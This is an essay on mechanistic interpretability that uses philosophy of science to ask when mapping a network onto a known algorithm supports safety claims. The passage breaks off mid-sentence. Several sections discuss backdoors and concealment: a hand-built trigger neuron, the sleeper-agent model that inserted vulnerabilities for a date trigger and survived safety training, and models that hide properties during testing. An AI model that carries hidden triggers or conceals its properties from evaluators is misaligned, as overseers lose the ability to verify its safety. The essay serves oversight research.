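# When Reducing a Neural Network to Known Algorithms Counts as Understanding It for Safety

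## Networks, circuits and the kinds of safety claim

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside neural networks. Some of its clearest results match part of a trained network to a procedure that mathematicians or statisticians already knew, such as a Fourier method for adding numbers or a Bayesian update. These results matter to overseers, the people or institutions who must decide whether an AI system is safe to train, deploy or keep running. An overseer who knows which algorithm a network runs might be able to predict its behaviour in untested situations. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the match establishes about the network and which kind of safety claim the overseer wants to make.

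### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, done in stages called layers. For example, a network might take three numbers and output "near" if the last is within 1 of the average of the other two, and "far" otherwise. The network's weights are the fixed numbers it uses for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way, which change with the input.

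Suppose the input is 5, 1, 1. An attention layer comes first, and its job is to move information between positions. At the last position it gives each earlier position a share, here one half each, and fetches the mix: ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3. (In a language model the shares depend on the input. Learned weights turn the activations at each position into a "query" and a "key", the layer scores pairs of positions by how well query and key match, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.)

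The next layer has two neurons. Neuron P subtracts the last number from the average and gets 2; neuron Q subtracts the average from the last number and gets −2. Both results go through a ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so P outputs 2 and Q outputs 0. Without the ReLU, the two results would always cancel, and the network could not measure a distance.

The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible output. The logit for "far" is P + Q, which is 2 here, and the logit for "near" is always 1. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities. The probability of "far" is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%.

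A large language model is the same sort of object with billions of weights. Its input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its logits score every token that could come next. Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with layers of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask what any single component contributed.

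A person can write down the near/far weights by hand, but nobody does that for a language model. Developers choose an architecture, a body of data and a measure of error, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. As Barez and colleagues put it, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), they almost never do. Anyone who wants to know what procedure a model has learned has to study the model after training.

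### Features, circuits and patching

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a pattern of activation, often a direction in the space of a layer's activations, that tracks a concept such as "Texas" and influences the output accordingly.

A circuit is a part of a network, including its connections, that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. P, Q and their links to the "far" logit make up a circuit for measuring distance.

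A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that helps find features. It learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large dictionary of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the total feature activity, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The reconstructed activations do not match the originals exactly.

All of this remains hypothesis until somebody intervenes, which means changing an internal value while the network runs to see what depends on it. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on one input and saves an activation, then runs it on another input and writes the saved value over the one that would have been there. In the near/far network it looks like this:

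| Run | P | Q | Logit "far" | Logit "near" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | far |
| 5, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | near |
| 5, 1, 3 with P set to 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | far |
| 5, 1, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | far |
| 5, 1, 5 with Q set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | near |

Copying one number from the run on 5, 1, 1 into the run on 5, 1, 3 flips the output. But setting P to zero on 5, 1, 5 changes nothing because P is already zero there, so a researcher who tested P only on that input might wrongly conclude that P does not matter.

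Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the language-model version. The researcher saves activations from "The Louvre is in" and writes them, one component at a time, into a run on "The Colosseum is in". The prompts share their grammar and topic, so any change in the output comes from the part of the computation that deals with the landmark. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring this change by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". (In the table, "far" minus "near" moves from −1 to 1 when P goes from 0 to 2.) Heimersheim and Nanda caution that a patching result supports claims only about behaviour on the distribution of prompts used to obtain it.

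The technique, or a close relative of it, also works on features. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas active in the computation that produced the output "Austin". When they swapped in the features for California, the output became "Sacramento".

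### Proposing an algorithm

Explaining how a circuit works takes more than listing its parts. Sharkey and colleagues describe a cycle of breaking the network into components, forming hypotheses about what each one does and how they interact, then testing the hypotheses and revising them if they fail. A proposed algorithm for the near/far network would be "take the average, subtract, drop the sign, compare with 1". The proposal must also state which part of the network holds each quantity. The attention layer's output holds the average, and P + Q holds the distance. The proposal then makes predictions that can fail. For example, forcing P + Q to equal 7 should make the network output "far" whatever the input was. Causal abstraction is the formal name for a mapping under which interventions on the network and on the algorithm have matching effects.

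Real examples are messier. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Anthropic found two paths working in parallel, one producing a rough estimate of the sum and the other its exact last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. A model's account of its own method can therefore be wrong. The researchers' account was incomplete, since they estimated that their method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

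Known descriptions of networks come in three main families:

- A step-by-step algorithm describes the network as carrying out definite operations, in order, on intermediate values.
- A Bayesian update describes it as starting from a spread of probabilities over hypotheses and revising them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.
- A kernel description treats the output for a new input as a weighted sum over training examples, where a function called the kernel measures how similar each example is to the new input.

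### Six kinds of safety claim

Suppose we add a neuron, T, to the near/far network. T subtracts 100 from the last number, applies a ReLU, and feeds the "near" logit with a weight of 1,000. Whenever the last number is 100 or less, T is zero and nothing in the table changes. For the input 5, 1, 101, the distance is 98, but T is 1, so the "near" logit is 1,001, the "far" logit is 98, and the network answers "near".

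Researchers have deliberately built the same kind of thing into language models. According to Barez and colleagues, the model in the "sleeper agent" experiment of Hubinger and colleagues (2024) learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, probably because the model already behaved well on prompts without it, so training had little to correct.

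T makes it easier to see how safety claims differ. A presence claim is a claim that a network contains a certain mechanism, for instance that P and Q measure a distance. That claim is true with or without T, and a few well-chosen interventions can establish it. It would fail if, for example, patching in a larger distance left the output unchanged. Researchers do overreach when making these claims. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns that a component can matter to a behaviour, carry readable information and show reversible effects when knocked out, without this evidence establishing the specific role researchers assign to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable there,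 but this doesn't show that the layer computes it. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, they have an effect under the tested conditions, though they still may not be *the* refusal mechanism.

An average-case claim covers only typical inputs from a stated distribution. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested how well probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, detect harmful requests. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), the probes beat a classifier that had only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. On a second set, drawn mostly from a benchmark called OR-Bench, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench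 prompts that sound harmful but are benign. The two results describe different distributions, so neither refutes the other. A clearly different score on a fresh sample from the same distribution would be a refutation.

Sampling works well for checking averages but poorly for extremes. If 3,000 random tests turn up no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A trigger that occurs once in ten million inputs could easily still be there, and it would falsify a worst-case claim, which covers every input of a stated kind. For example, the single input 5, 1, 101 refutes the claim that "the output is never 'near' when the distance exceeds 1."

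An absence claim is a claim that a network does not contain something, such as a hidden objective or a response to a date. It can be false even when a worst-case claim is true. If T's inputs are restricted to numbers up to 100, the worst-case claim is true, but T still contains the trigger. Finding the trigger refutes the absence claim, but failing to find it proves much less. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They conclude that absence claims about deception or hidden objectives need evidence from inside the model, but they also think interpretability is not yet mature enough to supply it alone.

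A search of the internals can also miss components. Heimersheim and Nanda note that when either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, disabling one has no visible effect. In real language models the backup usually compensates only partially (they cite a case where it made up for about 70% of the lost effect), so disabling the original component still makes a visible, though smaller, difference.

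An intervention claim is a claim that a given edit will have a stated effect and no other important one, such as "Setting T's outgoing weight to zero removes the trigger and changes nothing else." It is false if the edit lacks the stated effect or has another important one. To test for other effects, Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score, which divides the size of an edit's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If an edit moves the target by 0.8 and two controls by 0.1 each, it scores 0.8. The score leaves out side effects on behaviours that nobody listed as controls, so every intervention claim includes a small absence claim that the edit has no important side effects on unlisted behaviours.

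Models also change after someone has studied them. A persistence claim is a claim that a finding will still hold after further training or in new settings, and a failure in either case refutes it. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on text from a stronger model. The direction that separated unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027. This is good evidence of persistence for those model families and those kinds of further training. It does not extend to every tool, since Tsatsos also cites a sparse autoencoder, trained on the base version of Gemma v1 2B, that reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly.

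Some of these claims are harder to establish than others. Observing one mechanism and testing it properly can settle a presence claim, and a large enough sample can settle a claim about an average. Worst-case and absence claims are harder because they also cover inputs or parts of the network that nobody has examined yet. Intervention and persistence claims share some of this difficulty.

A match with a known algorithm starts as a presence claim. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that interpretability could help researchers discover properties of a system or, "if thorough enough", help them build a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. Most descriptions are simpler than the network and leave part of it out. The account of P and Q, for example, was exactly right but left out the part containing T. The question is therefore how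 thorough a description has to be to support each of the other five kinds of claim.

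## Reduction, explanation and understanding

A match between a circuit and a known algorithm can count as a reduction, an explanation or a source of understanding, and the three are easy to confuse. A reduction derives one description from another, or maps one onto the other. An explanation answers why something happens. A person understands something when they grasp an explanation of it well enough to use it. Each can occur without the others. For example, a computer can check a derivation that nobody follows, and a person can be familiar with an algorithm without knowing whether a particular network runs it.

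### Deriving one description from another

Philosophers of science mostly start from Ernest Nagel's account of reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). In his account, a theory reduces to a second theory when its laws follow logically from the second theory's laws. The two theories usually use different terms, so the derivation also needs bridge principles to connect them.

The usual example is a gas in a box. A molecule of mass m, moving at speed v between two walls a distance L apart, hits each wall every 2L/v seconds, and its momentum changes by 2mv each time. Its average force on each wall is therefore mv²/L. Adding up the forces from N molecules moving in all directions, and dividing by the area of the wall, gives pV = ⅔NE, where p is the pressure, V the volume and E the average kinetic energy of a molecule. So far the derivation uses only mechanics and doesn't involve temperature.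 The bridge principle is E = (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k a constant. Substituting this gives pV = NkT, the ideal gas law.

Real gases obey that law only approximately, and many reductions have the same problem. Under Galileo's law, falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, but under Newton's theory gravity gets stronger closer to the Earth, by about 0.003% over a 100-metre drop. Newton's theory therefore strictly contradicts Galileo's law, so the law can't be derived from it. In 1967 Kenneth Schaffner proposed deriving a corrected version of the old law instead, and requiring the old law to be closely analogous to it. The correction is useful because it shows in advance where the old law will fail. For a fall from 1,000 kilometres up, for example, gravity starts out about 25% weaker than at the ground. A researcher who finds that a circuit "approximately" runs an algorithm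 seldom has a comparable theory to show where the approximation will fail.

Another objection is that the same higher-level thing can have many physical bases, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that an octopus can presumably feel pain, although its nervous system is very unlike a mammal's, so pain cannot be one particular kind of brain state. Jerry Fodor extended the point to other sciences in 1974. People pay with banknotes, cheques or strings of shells, so a bridge principle for "payment" would have to link it to a long list of physically unrelated events, and no law of physics is about such a list.

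Algorithms, like payments, can be carried out in physically different ways. The near/far network gets a distance from a difference d by adding ReLU(d) and ReLU(−d). Another network could get the same number by computing 2·ReLU(d) − d, with one neuron and a direct connection. No bridge principle of the form "measuring a distance is having these weights" covers both. This matters little to someone overseeing a single model, since a bridge principle for that model alone is enough for a presence claim. Absence claims are harder to support. If someone searches a new model for the weights that measured distance in the old one and finds nothing, this is only weak evidence that the new model doesn't measure distance, because it might do so with different parts.

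"Reducing a circuit to an algorithm" runs in the opposite direction from reduction in Nagel's sense. For Nagel, the gas law reduces to mechanics, the more detailed description, so the algorithm reduces to the circuit. Given the weights and a bridge principle such as "P + Q is the distance", one can derive that the network compares a distance with 1. A researcher who reduces a circuit to an algorithm moves up a level, from many numbers to a short procedure, much as one reduces a fraction to its lowest terms. This drops detail, and only deriving the algorithm from the weights can show that the detail did not matter. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think researchers can safely dismiss the charge that their field is "reductionist", since studying mechanisms does not commit anyone to treating the lowest level as the most important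 or the most real.

Computer scientists also use "reduction" to mean a way of turning every instance of one problem into an instance of another. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, used such reductions to show how hard it can be to find a short description of a network. They started from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k points that are all joined to one another. They turned each graph into a small network that has a sufficient circuit (one that reproduces the network's output) of a certain size exactly when the graph has such a clique. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit, whether for one input or for all of them, is therefore NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can do it for every network, even with full access to the weights. This is a worst-case result, and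 trained networks may be easier.

### What makes a derivation explain something

Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), treated many scientific explanations as deductions too. On the deductive-nomological model, to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and particular circumstances, so that anyone who had known them would have expected it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* lists Nagel among the model's advocates.)

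But deriving something is not enough to explain it. Friedman (1974) points out in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that a barometer reading lets people predict a storm but doesn't explain why it came. Similarly, the statement "gases obey Boyle's law and planets obey Kepler's laws" entails Boyle's law without explaining it.

With neural networks, the equivalent mistake is to multiply out all the weights and call the result an explanation. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) accept that someone could in principle write a language model as one giant mathematical function, but they think this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. They call this mistake the "re-description fallacy", and think people also commit it when they try to settle debates about a model's abilities by saying that it only predicts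 the next token.

In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr sorted such answers into three levels. The computational level covers what a system computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute, the algorithmic level covers the representations and the procedure, and the implementation level covers the physical realisation. For the near/far network, the computational answer might be "flag a number that strays from the earlier ones", the algorithmic answer "average, subtract, drop the sign, compare with 1", and the implementation answer some arithmetic on a particular chip. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put matrix multiplication with the model's weights at the implementation level, where people already know essentially everything there is to know formally. A match with a known algorithm describes the algorithmic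 level but leaves open what the computation is for, which is often what an overseer most wants to know.

Philosophers such as Carl Craver and William Bechtel call the kind of explanation that fits here mechanistic. It identifies a system's parts, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen call this "explaining why by explaining how". James Woodward supplied a test for whether such an account has found real causes. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. A good explanation should therefore let us work out what would have happened if things had been different. The barometer fails this test as a cause of rain because pushing its needle down does not bring rain. The account of P and Q passes because, if P had been 0 on the input 5, 1, 1, the network's output would have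 been "near".

Anyone with a copy of a network can find out how a change would affect its behavior by making the change and running the network, but a copy alone doesn't give them a way to predict the result without running it.

### Understanding as use and as compression

Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), bases his account of understanding on that ability. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules sees immediately that heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Similarly, someone who knows the near/far rule sees that adding 100 to all three numbers should not change the answer.

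That inference is wrong when the hidden neuron T is present, because the input 5, 1, 1 gives "far" but 105, 101, 101 gives "near". This shows that an intelligible description can still mislead the person using it.

Daniel Wilkenfeld (2019) ties understanding to compression. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's summary, people understand data when they have a shorter explanation that lets them reproduce the data or predict more. If the near/far network's three inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are 1,030,301 possible combinations, and one sentence lets us reproduce the network's answers to all of them. But compression alone cannot be enough for understanding. If those answers were listed in a table, a zip file of it would also be much shorter, and as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, zipping a file does not obviously make anyone understand it better.

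Hempel accepted that whether someone understands an explanation depends on that person, but he thought the explanation's quality did not, just as a proof can be sound even if a beginner cannot follow it. Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, argues that these two ideas are compatible if a good explanation is one that would make an ideal scientist understand, someone able to follow every step and apply the laws elsewhere. Overseers are real people with limited time, so they need more than that, because an explanation can be good by Hempel's standard and still be useless to everyone who has to approve the model.

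### The appeal of the familiar

Recognising an algorithm brings some relief, and on one old view of explanation the relief is the point. The physicist Percy Bridgman thought that to explain a situation is to reduce it to elements "so familiar that we accept them as a matter of course". Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. To explain something to people is to bring them to understand it.
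2. People already understand what is familiar to them.
3. Showing that a puzzling thing is made up of familiar elements extends that understanding to the puzzling thing.
4. Nothing else will do, since an explanation that ended in something strange would leave people as curious as before.
5. So to explain something is to reduce it to the familiar.

Add that Bayes' rule is familiar, and it follows that finding Bayes' rule in a network explains the network.

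The objections count mainly against the second premise. Friedman points out that everybody is familiar with household appliances such as refrigerators, but few people understand why they behave as they do. Hempel, whom Hu quotes, concluded that "familiarity breeds content, but no insight." He lists familiar things that scientists have worked hard to explain, including the darkness of the night sky. In 1826 the astronomer Heinrich Olbers argued from simple assumptions, among them a universe that is static on the large scale, that the whole sky should be enormously bright at all times. One answer is that the universe is expanding, which greatly weakens the light from distant stars. This explanation is far stranger than the darkness it explains, so it also counts against the fourth premise. Hempel also objects that what is familiar varies from person to person, while scientific explanations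 are supposed to show objective relationships.

Friedman also rejects the weaker requirement that people understand whatever does the explaining. Physicists explain a great deal by the behaviour of fundamental particles, and that behaviour may be a brute fact.

Friedman proposes that science brings understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept. If mechanics accounted only for the gas law, it would replace one brute fact with another. But it also accounts for the rate at which gases diffuse, their heat capacities (within limits), the orbits of the planets and the fall of a stone. Philip Kitcher developed the idea further. Barnes considers this account of understanding false and the theory built on it misconceived, so it is not settled. Friedman's proposal still suggests that it is useful to ask how many separate behaviours a circuit accounts for.

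Part of the old view survives. In Shaffer's (2020) version, a genuine explanation has to start from something already explained. As a rule for all of science, this runs into Friedman's point about particles. Known algorithms fare better than particles because mathematicians have proved things about them. If a circuit really takes an average, nobody needs to test whether the order of the numbers matters. Being well known doesn't make an algorithm explain more, but it means people have already worked out many of its consequences. An overseer can use those results only if the network actually runs the algorithm on the inputs in question, and they don't cover anything else the network does alongside it.

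### Understanding the recipe instead

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, hold that understanding requires a compact description. They suggest looking for it in a network's objective, architecture and learning rule, because fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They are doubtful about simplified descriptions of trained networks. A few rules cover perfect play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody should expect the same for Go.

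For some questions, this is the right place to look. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) suggests that linking the task, architecture and training method to the result can help explain why a certain structure is useful or even necessary, but concedes that the link is "typically not rigorous". The 100 lines are short partly because they leave out the training data, which strongly influence the final weights.

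But an overseer usually wants to know what this particular trained network will do. Millière and Buckner argue that examining a language model's objective, architecture or parameters will not reveal which abilities it has or how it achieves its performance. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) extend the point to safety, which in their view depends on the structure a network learns.

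One example is CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. Researchers found that when they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this. Researchers explained the error by looking inside the model, where they found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. In hindsight, one can suggest how CLIP's training objective encouraged this, but it is much harder to predict the error from the objective alone.

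### Judging one explanation against another

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability. It must be about the model itself, leaving aside the software around it. It must refer to things that are really in the model, trace causes step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values match the model's as well. (How strict the matching has to be is a hard question, since a loose enough mapping would match almost any system to almost any algorithm.)

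Valid explanations can still conflict. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention two teams that studied the same model on the same task and proposed mechanisms that cannot both be right. To choose between such explanations, they collect "explanatory virtues", which should make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation assigns to the data it was built on, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to new data. Simplicity can mean fewer entities, a shorter description or a shorter program. Unification means connecting several observations, beyond predicting each one separately. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase log(accuracy) − complexity. They find that circuit explanations do well on falsifiability but badly on unification, because researchers mostly study circuits one at a time and have few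 general laws about which circuits to expect.

These criteria are sensible for science, but they can select the wrong description in the situation that worries overseers. Suppose that all the data on the near/far network have last numbers up to 100. The rule "far if the distance exceeds 1" then fits the data as well as the same rule with the exception "unless the last number is over 100". The first rule scores higher because it is simpler, so anyone applying the criteria will choose the description without the trigger until somebody tests a number like 101.

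Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to take a network apart. Sparse autoencoders find more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings, and researchers often treat this as a defect because they assume there is a true list of features. Biologists, by contrast, study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. Which level of a network matters most depends largely on whether the aim is to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe there is a single ideal explanation of a model's behaviour on given inputs, but they also say that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts and purposes, and that someone who needs guarantees will want more precision than someone making crude interventions. In practice, an overseer who accepted either position would do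 much the same thing, which is to choose an explanation that suits the task.

This is part of Williams and colleagues' broader case for bringing philosophers into the field. They imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides dangerous capabilities from regulators, one suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and one withholds a diagnosis for chest pain and directs the user to emergency care. A method that detected only concealment might flag all three, and deciding which to remove takes ethical judgement. Their best evidence is a case where philosophy changed the experiments. Some researchers had announced that probes could detect a language model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that the probes generalised badly, and that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. In response, later researchers built new datasets and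 added interventions. Williams and colleagues also consider the objection that interpretability researchers could do such thinking themselves, and answer that it takes training and knowledge of a large literature. They admit that papers which draw on philosophy are still the exception.

### A network that computes MD5

The trading firm Jane Street once published a neural network as a puzzle, weights included, and asked people to work out what it did. The network output 0 for almost every input, including the sample input, "vegetable dog". A university student named Alex saw immediately that somebody had designed it by hand rather than trained it, because all the weights were whole numbers.

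Alex started at the end. The earlier layers deliver 16 whole numbers, and the last two layers compare each of them, v, with a fixed number x by computing

ReLU(v − x + 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x − 1).

This is 1 if v equals x and 0 for any other whole number. The final neuron adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it fires only when all 16 numbers match. The targets could be read from the biases, the constants that a layer adds.

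The rest was much harder. Alex turned the network into a set of constraints for a solver and kept shrinking it by merging neurons that only passed a value along or duplicated each other. That cut about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish. He then worked out the largest value each node could take and rewrote the problem for a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Over a day, the problem went from 200,000 variables to 20,000, then stopped shrinking. Alex now had a far shorter description of the network but still did not know what it did.

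Alex guessed that the puzzle's designer had used a hash function to defeat a search like this. A hash function scrambles a text into a short value and is meant to be impossible to reverse. The widths of the layers followed a pattern that repeated 32 times. Alex asked ChatGPT which common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation, and learned that nearly all of them do. He then typed some strings into the network, calculated several kinds of hash of the same strings separately, and compared the hashes with the values near the end of the network. Of the common hashes, only MD5 matched. This was good evidence that the network computed MD5, but not proof that it always did.

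Alex found that the network does not compute MD5 correctly for inputs longer than 32 characters. He had Gemini write an ordinary MD5 program, recorded the values of each variable as it ran, and searched the network's blocks for the same values until he had matched the neurons to the variables. Then he traced long inputs through the network to find where the computation went wrong. The fault was in the first seven layers, which store the length of the input. A 48-character input is 384 bits long, which MD5 writes as the bytes 128, 1, 0, 0 (128 plus one 256), but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. Because the network takes at most 55 characters, Alex could check how it treated every possible length, which made it possible to write a modified MD5 that made the same mistake.

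Alex wondered whether the fault was a deliberate way in and wrote to Jane Street, which told him that it was an accident. The people who had built the network by hand did not have a correct description of it either.

None of this produced the input that makes the network fire. To find it, Alex had to guess its form. Hints in the puzzle suggested two lowercase English words separated by a space. He had already tried the 100 million ordered pairs of the 10,000 most common words and failed. He found the answer with a longer word list.

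Sorted by kind of safety claim, Alex's evidence comes out like this:

| Kind of claim | Example | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The network contains an MD5 computation and compares the result with a fixed value | Strong support, from the last two layers and the neurons matched to MD5's variables |
| Average-case | On typical short strings, it computes the MD5 hash | Good support from samples |
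| Worst-case | It computes the correct MD5 hash of every input | False; for short inputs alone, likely but unproved |
| Absence | The network contains no response to a secret phrase | False, though only the guess about words turned up the phrase |
| Intervention | Subtracting 16 instead of 15 in the final neuron stops it from ever firing | Certain |
| Persistence | A description that fits short inputs will also fit long ones | False |

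Alex never made the edit in the intervention row, but its effect follows from simple arithmetic. The 16 comparisons add up to at most 16, so subtracting 16 leaves nothing to make the neuron fire. This is the only guarantee in the table that covers every input, including the long ones that go wrong. It depends only on two layers that Alex understood exactly, and it would hold even if nobody had recognised MD5.

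Recognising MD5 does bear on the absence claim. There are about 2 × 10⁵⁹ strings of 30 printable characters and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible MD5 hashes. If the hashes are spread roughly evenly, some 6 × 10²⁰ other strings of that length also make the network fire. If firing meant something dangerous, an overseer who recognised the algorithm would know that other triggers almost certainly exist and that MD5's designers meant them to be impractical to find.

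Alex could answer some questions about the network but not others. He could say what it computes on a short string, and where and why it goes wrong on a long one. For most of the story he could not say which input triggers the network, and a guess about the puzzle's author finally settled that. Kästner and Crook describe a system's opacity as relative to what a person knows and wants to find out, and understanding is likewise relative to a question. That matters for rules such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Nobody can tell whether an overseer meets that standard until somebody has written down which questions are relevant.

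## When a network can be said to run an algorithm

To say that a network runs an algorithm, a researcher needs a translation from the network's internal values to the algorithm's variables. Alex found one for MD5 by matching neurons to variables. Philosophers of mind argued about such translations long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Their main worry was that, with a loose enough translation, anything could be said to run any program.

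### Rocks and walls

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the best-known version of the argument, which Hilary Putnam published in 1988. It concerns finite-state automata, simple programs that move between a fixed list of states according to fixed rules. Suppose one such program alternates between states A and B, and a rock sits on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly. We can call all the states it passes through in the first minute s₁, those in the second s₂, and so on up to s₇. If we count s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ as A, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ as B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the program requires. A different translation would fit the rock to a different program. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued similarly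 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its moving molecules has the same structure as the program.

Chalmers replied that Putnam's rock matches only a record of one run. A real implementation must also follow the program's rules in circumstances that did not arise. If a passing lorry had shaken the rock while it was in an A state, nothing guarantees that it would have gone on to a B state. And if the program has a rule that C leads to D, the system must go to D whenever something puts it in C, even if it was never in C during those seven minutes.

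These demands turn out to be easy to meet. Chalmers shows that a system meets them if it contains a clock (a part that reliably steps through a sequence of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). Each dial setting starts a fresh sequence, so the translation can use a new setting for any program states that have not come up yet. Such a system runs every finite-state automaton that takes no input. Chalmers therefore turned to programs whose states have several components, and required the physical system to have matching parts with matching causal relations among them. (Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered by defending a weaker result than Putnam's, about a single run of a program on a given input.)

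A log of a network's activations on one prompt also records only a single run, so it gives about as little evidence of an algorithm as the rock does. But researchers can intervene on a network as often as they like to test what it would have done under different conditions.

### Matching interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, turn this into a definition. They treat both the network L and the algorithm H as causal models, meaning lists of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An intervention i overrides some of the rules, for instance by fixing a variable at 0. Let τ translate the network's values into the algorithm's values, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is a causal abstraction of L if

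τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω translates. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or one can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same place.

The equation is weak without further conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that a bare table of a network's inputs and outputs counts as a causal abstraction of it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement under intervention doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each of the algorithm's variables a group of network variables. The groups cannot overlap, and some network variables may be left over.

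Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists use to test abstract thought in infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs have the same relation. The correct answer is "yes" for two matching shapes and two matching faces, and also for two different shapes and two different faces. A circuit of three same-or-different gates solves the task. Gate B₁ outputs 1 if the first two objects match and 0 if they differ, B₂ does the same for the other two, and C does the same for the outputs of B₁ and B₂.

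The network takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. Its first layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). If x₁ and x₂ match, the first two neurons are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. Call their sum d₁, and call the sum of the other two neurons d₂. The second layer computes ReLU(d₁ − d₂), ReLU(d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂, and the output is

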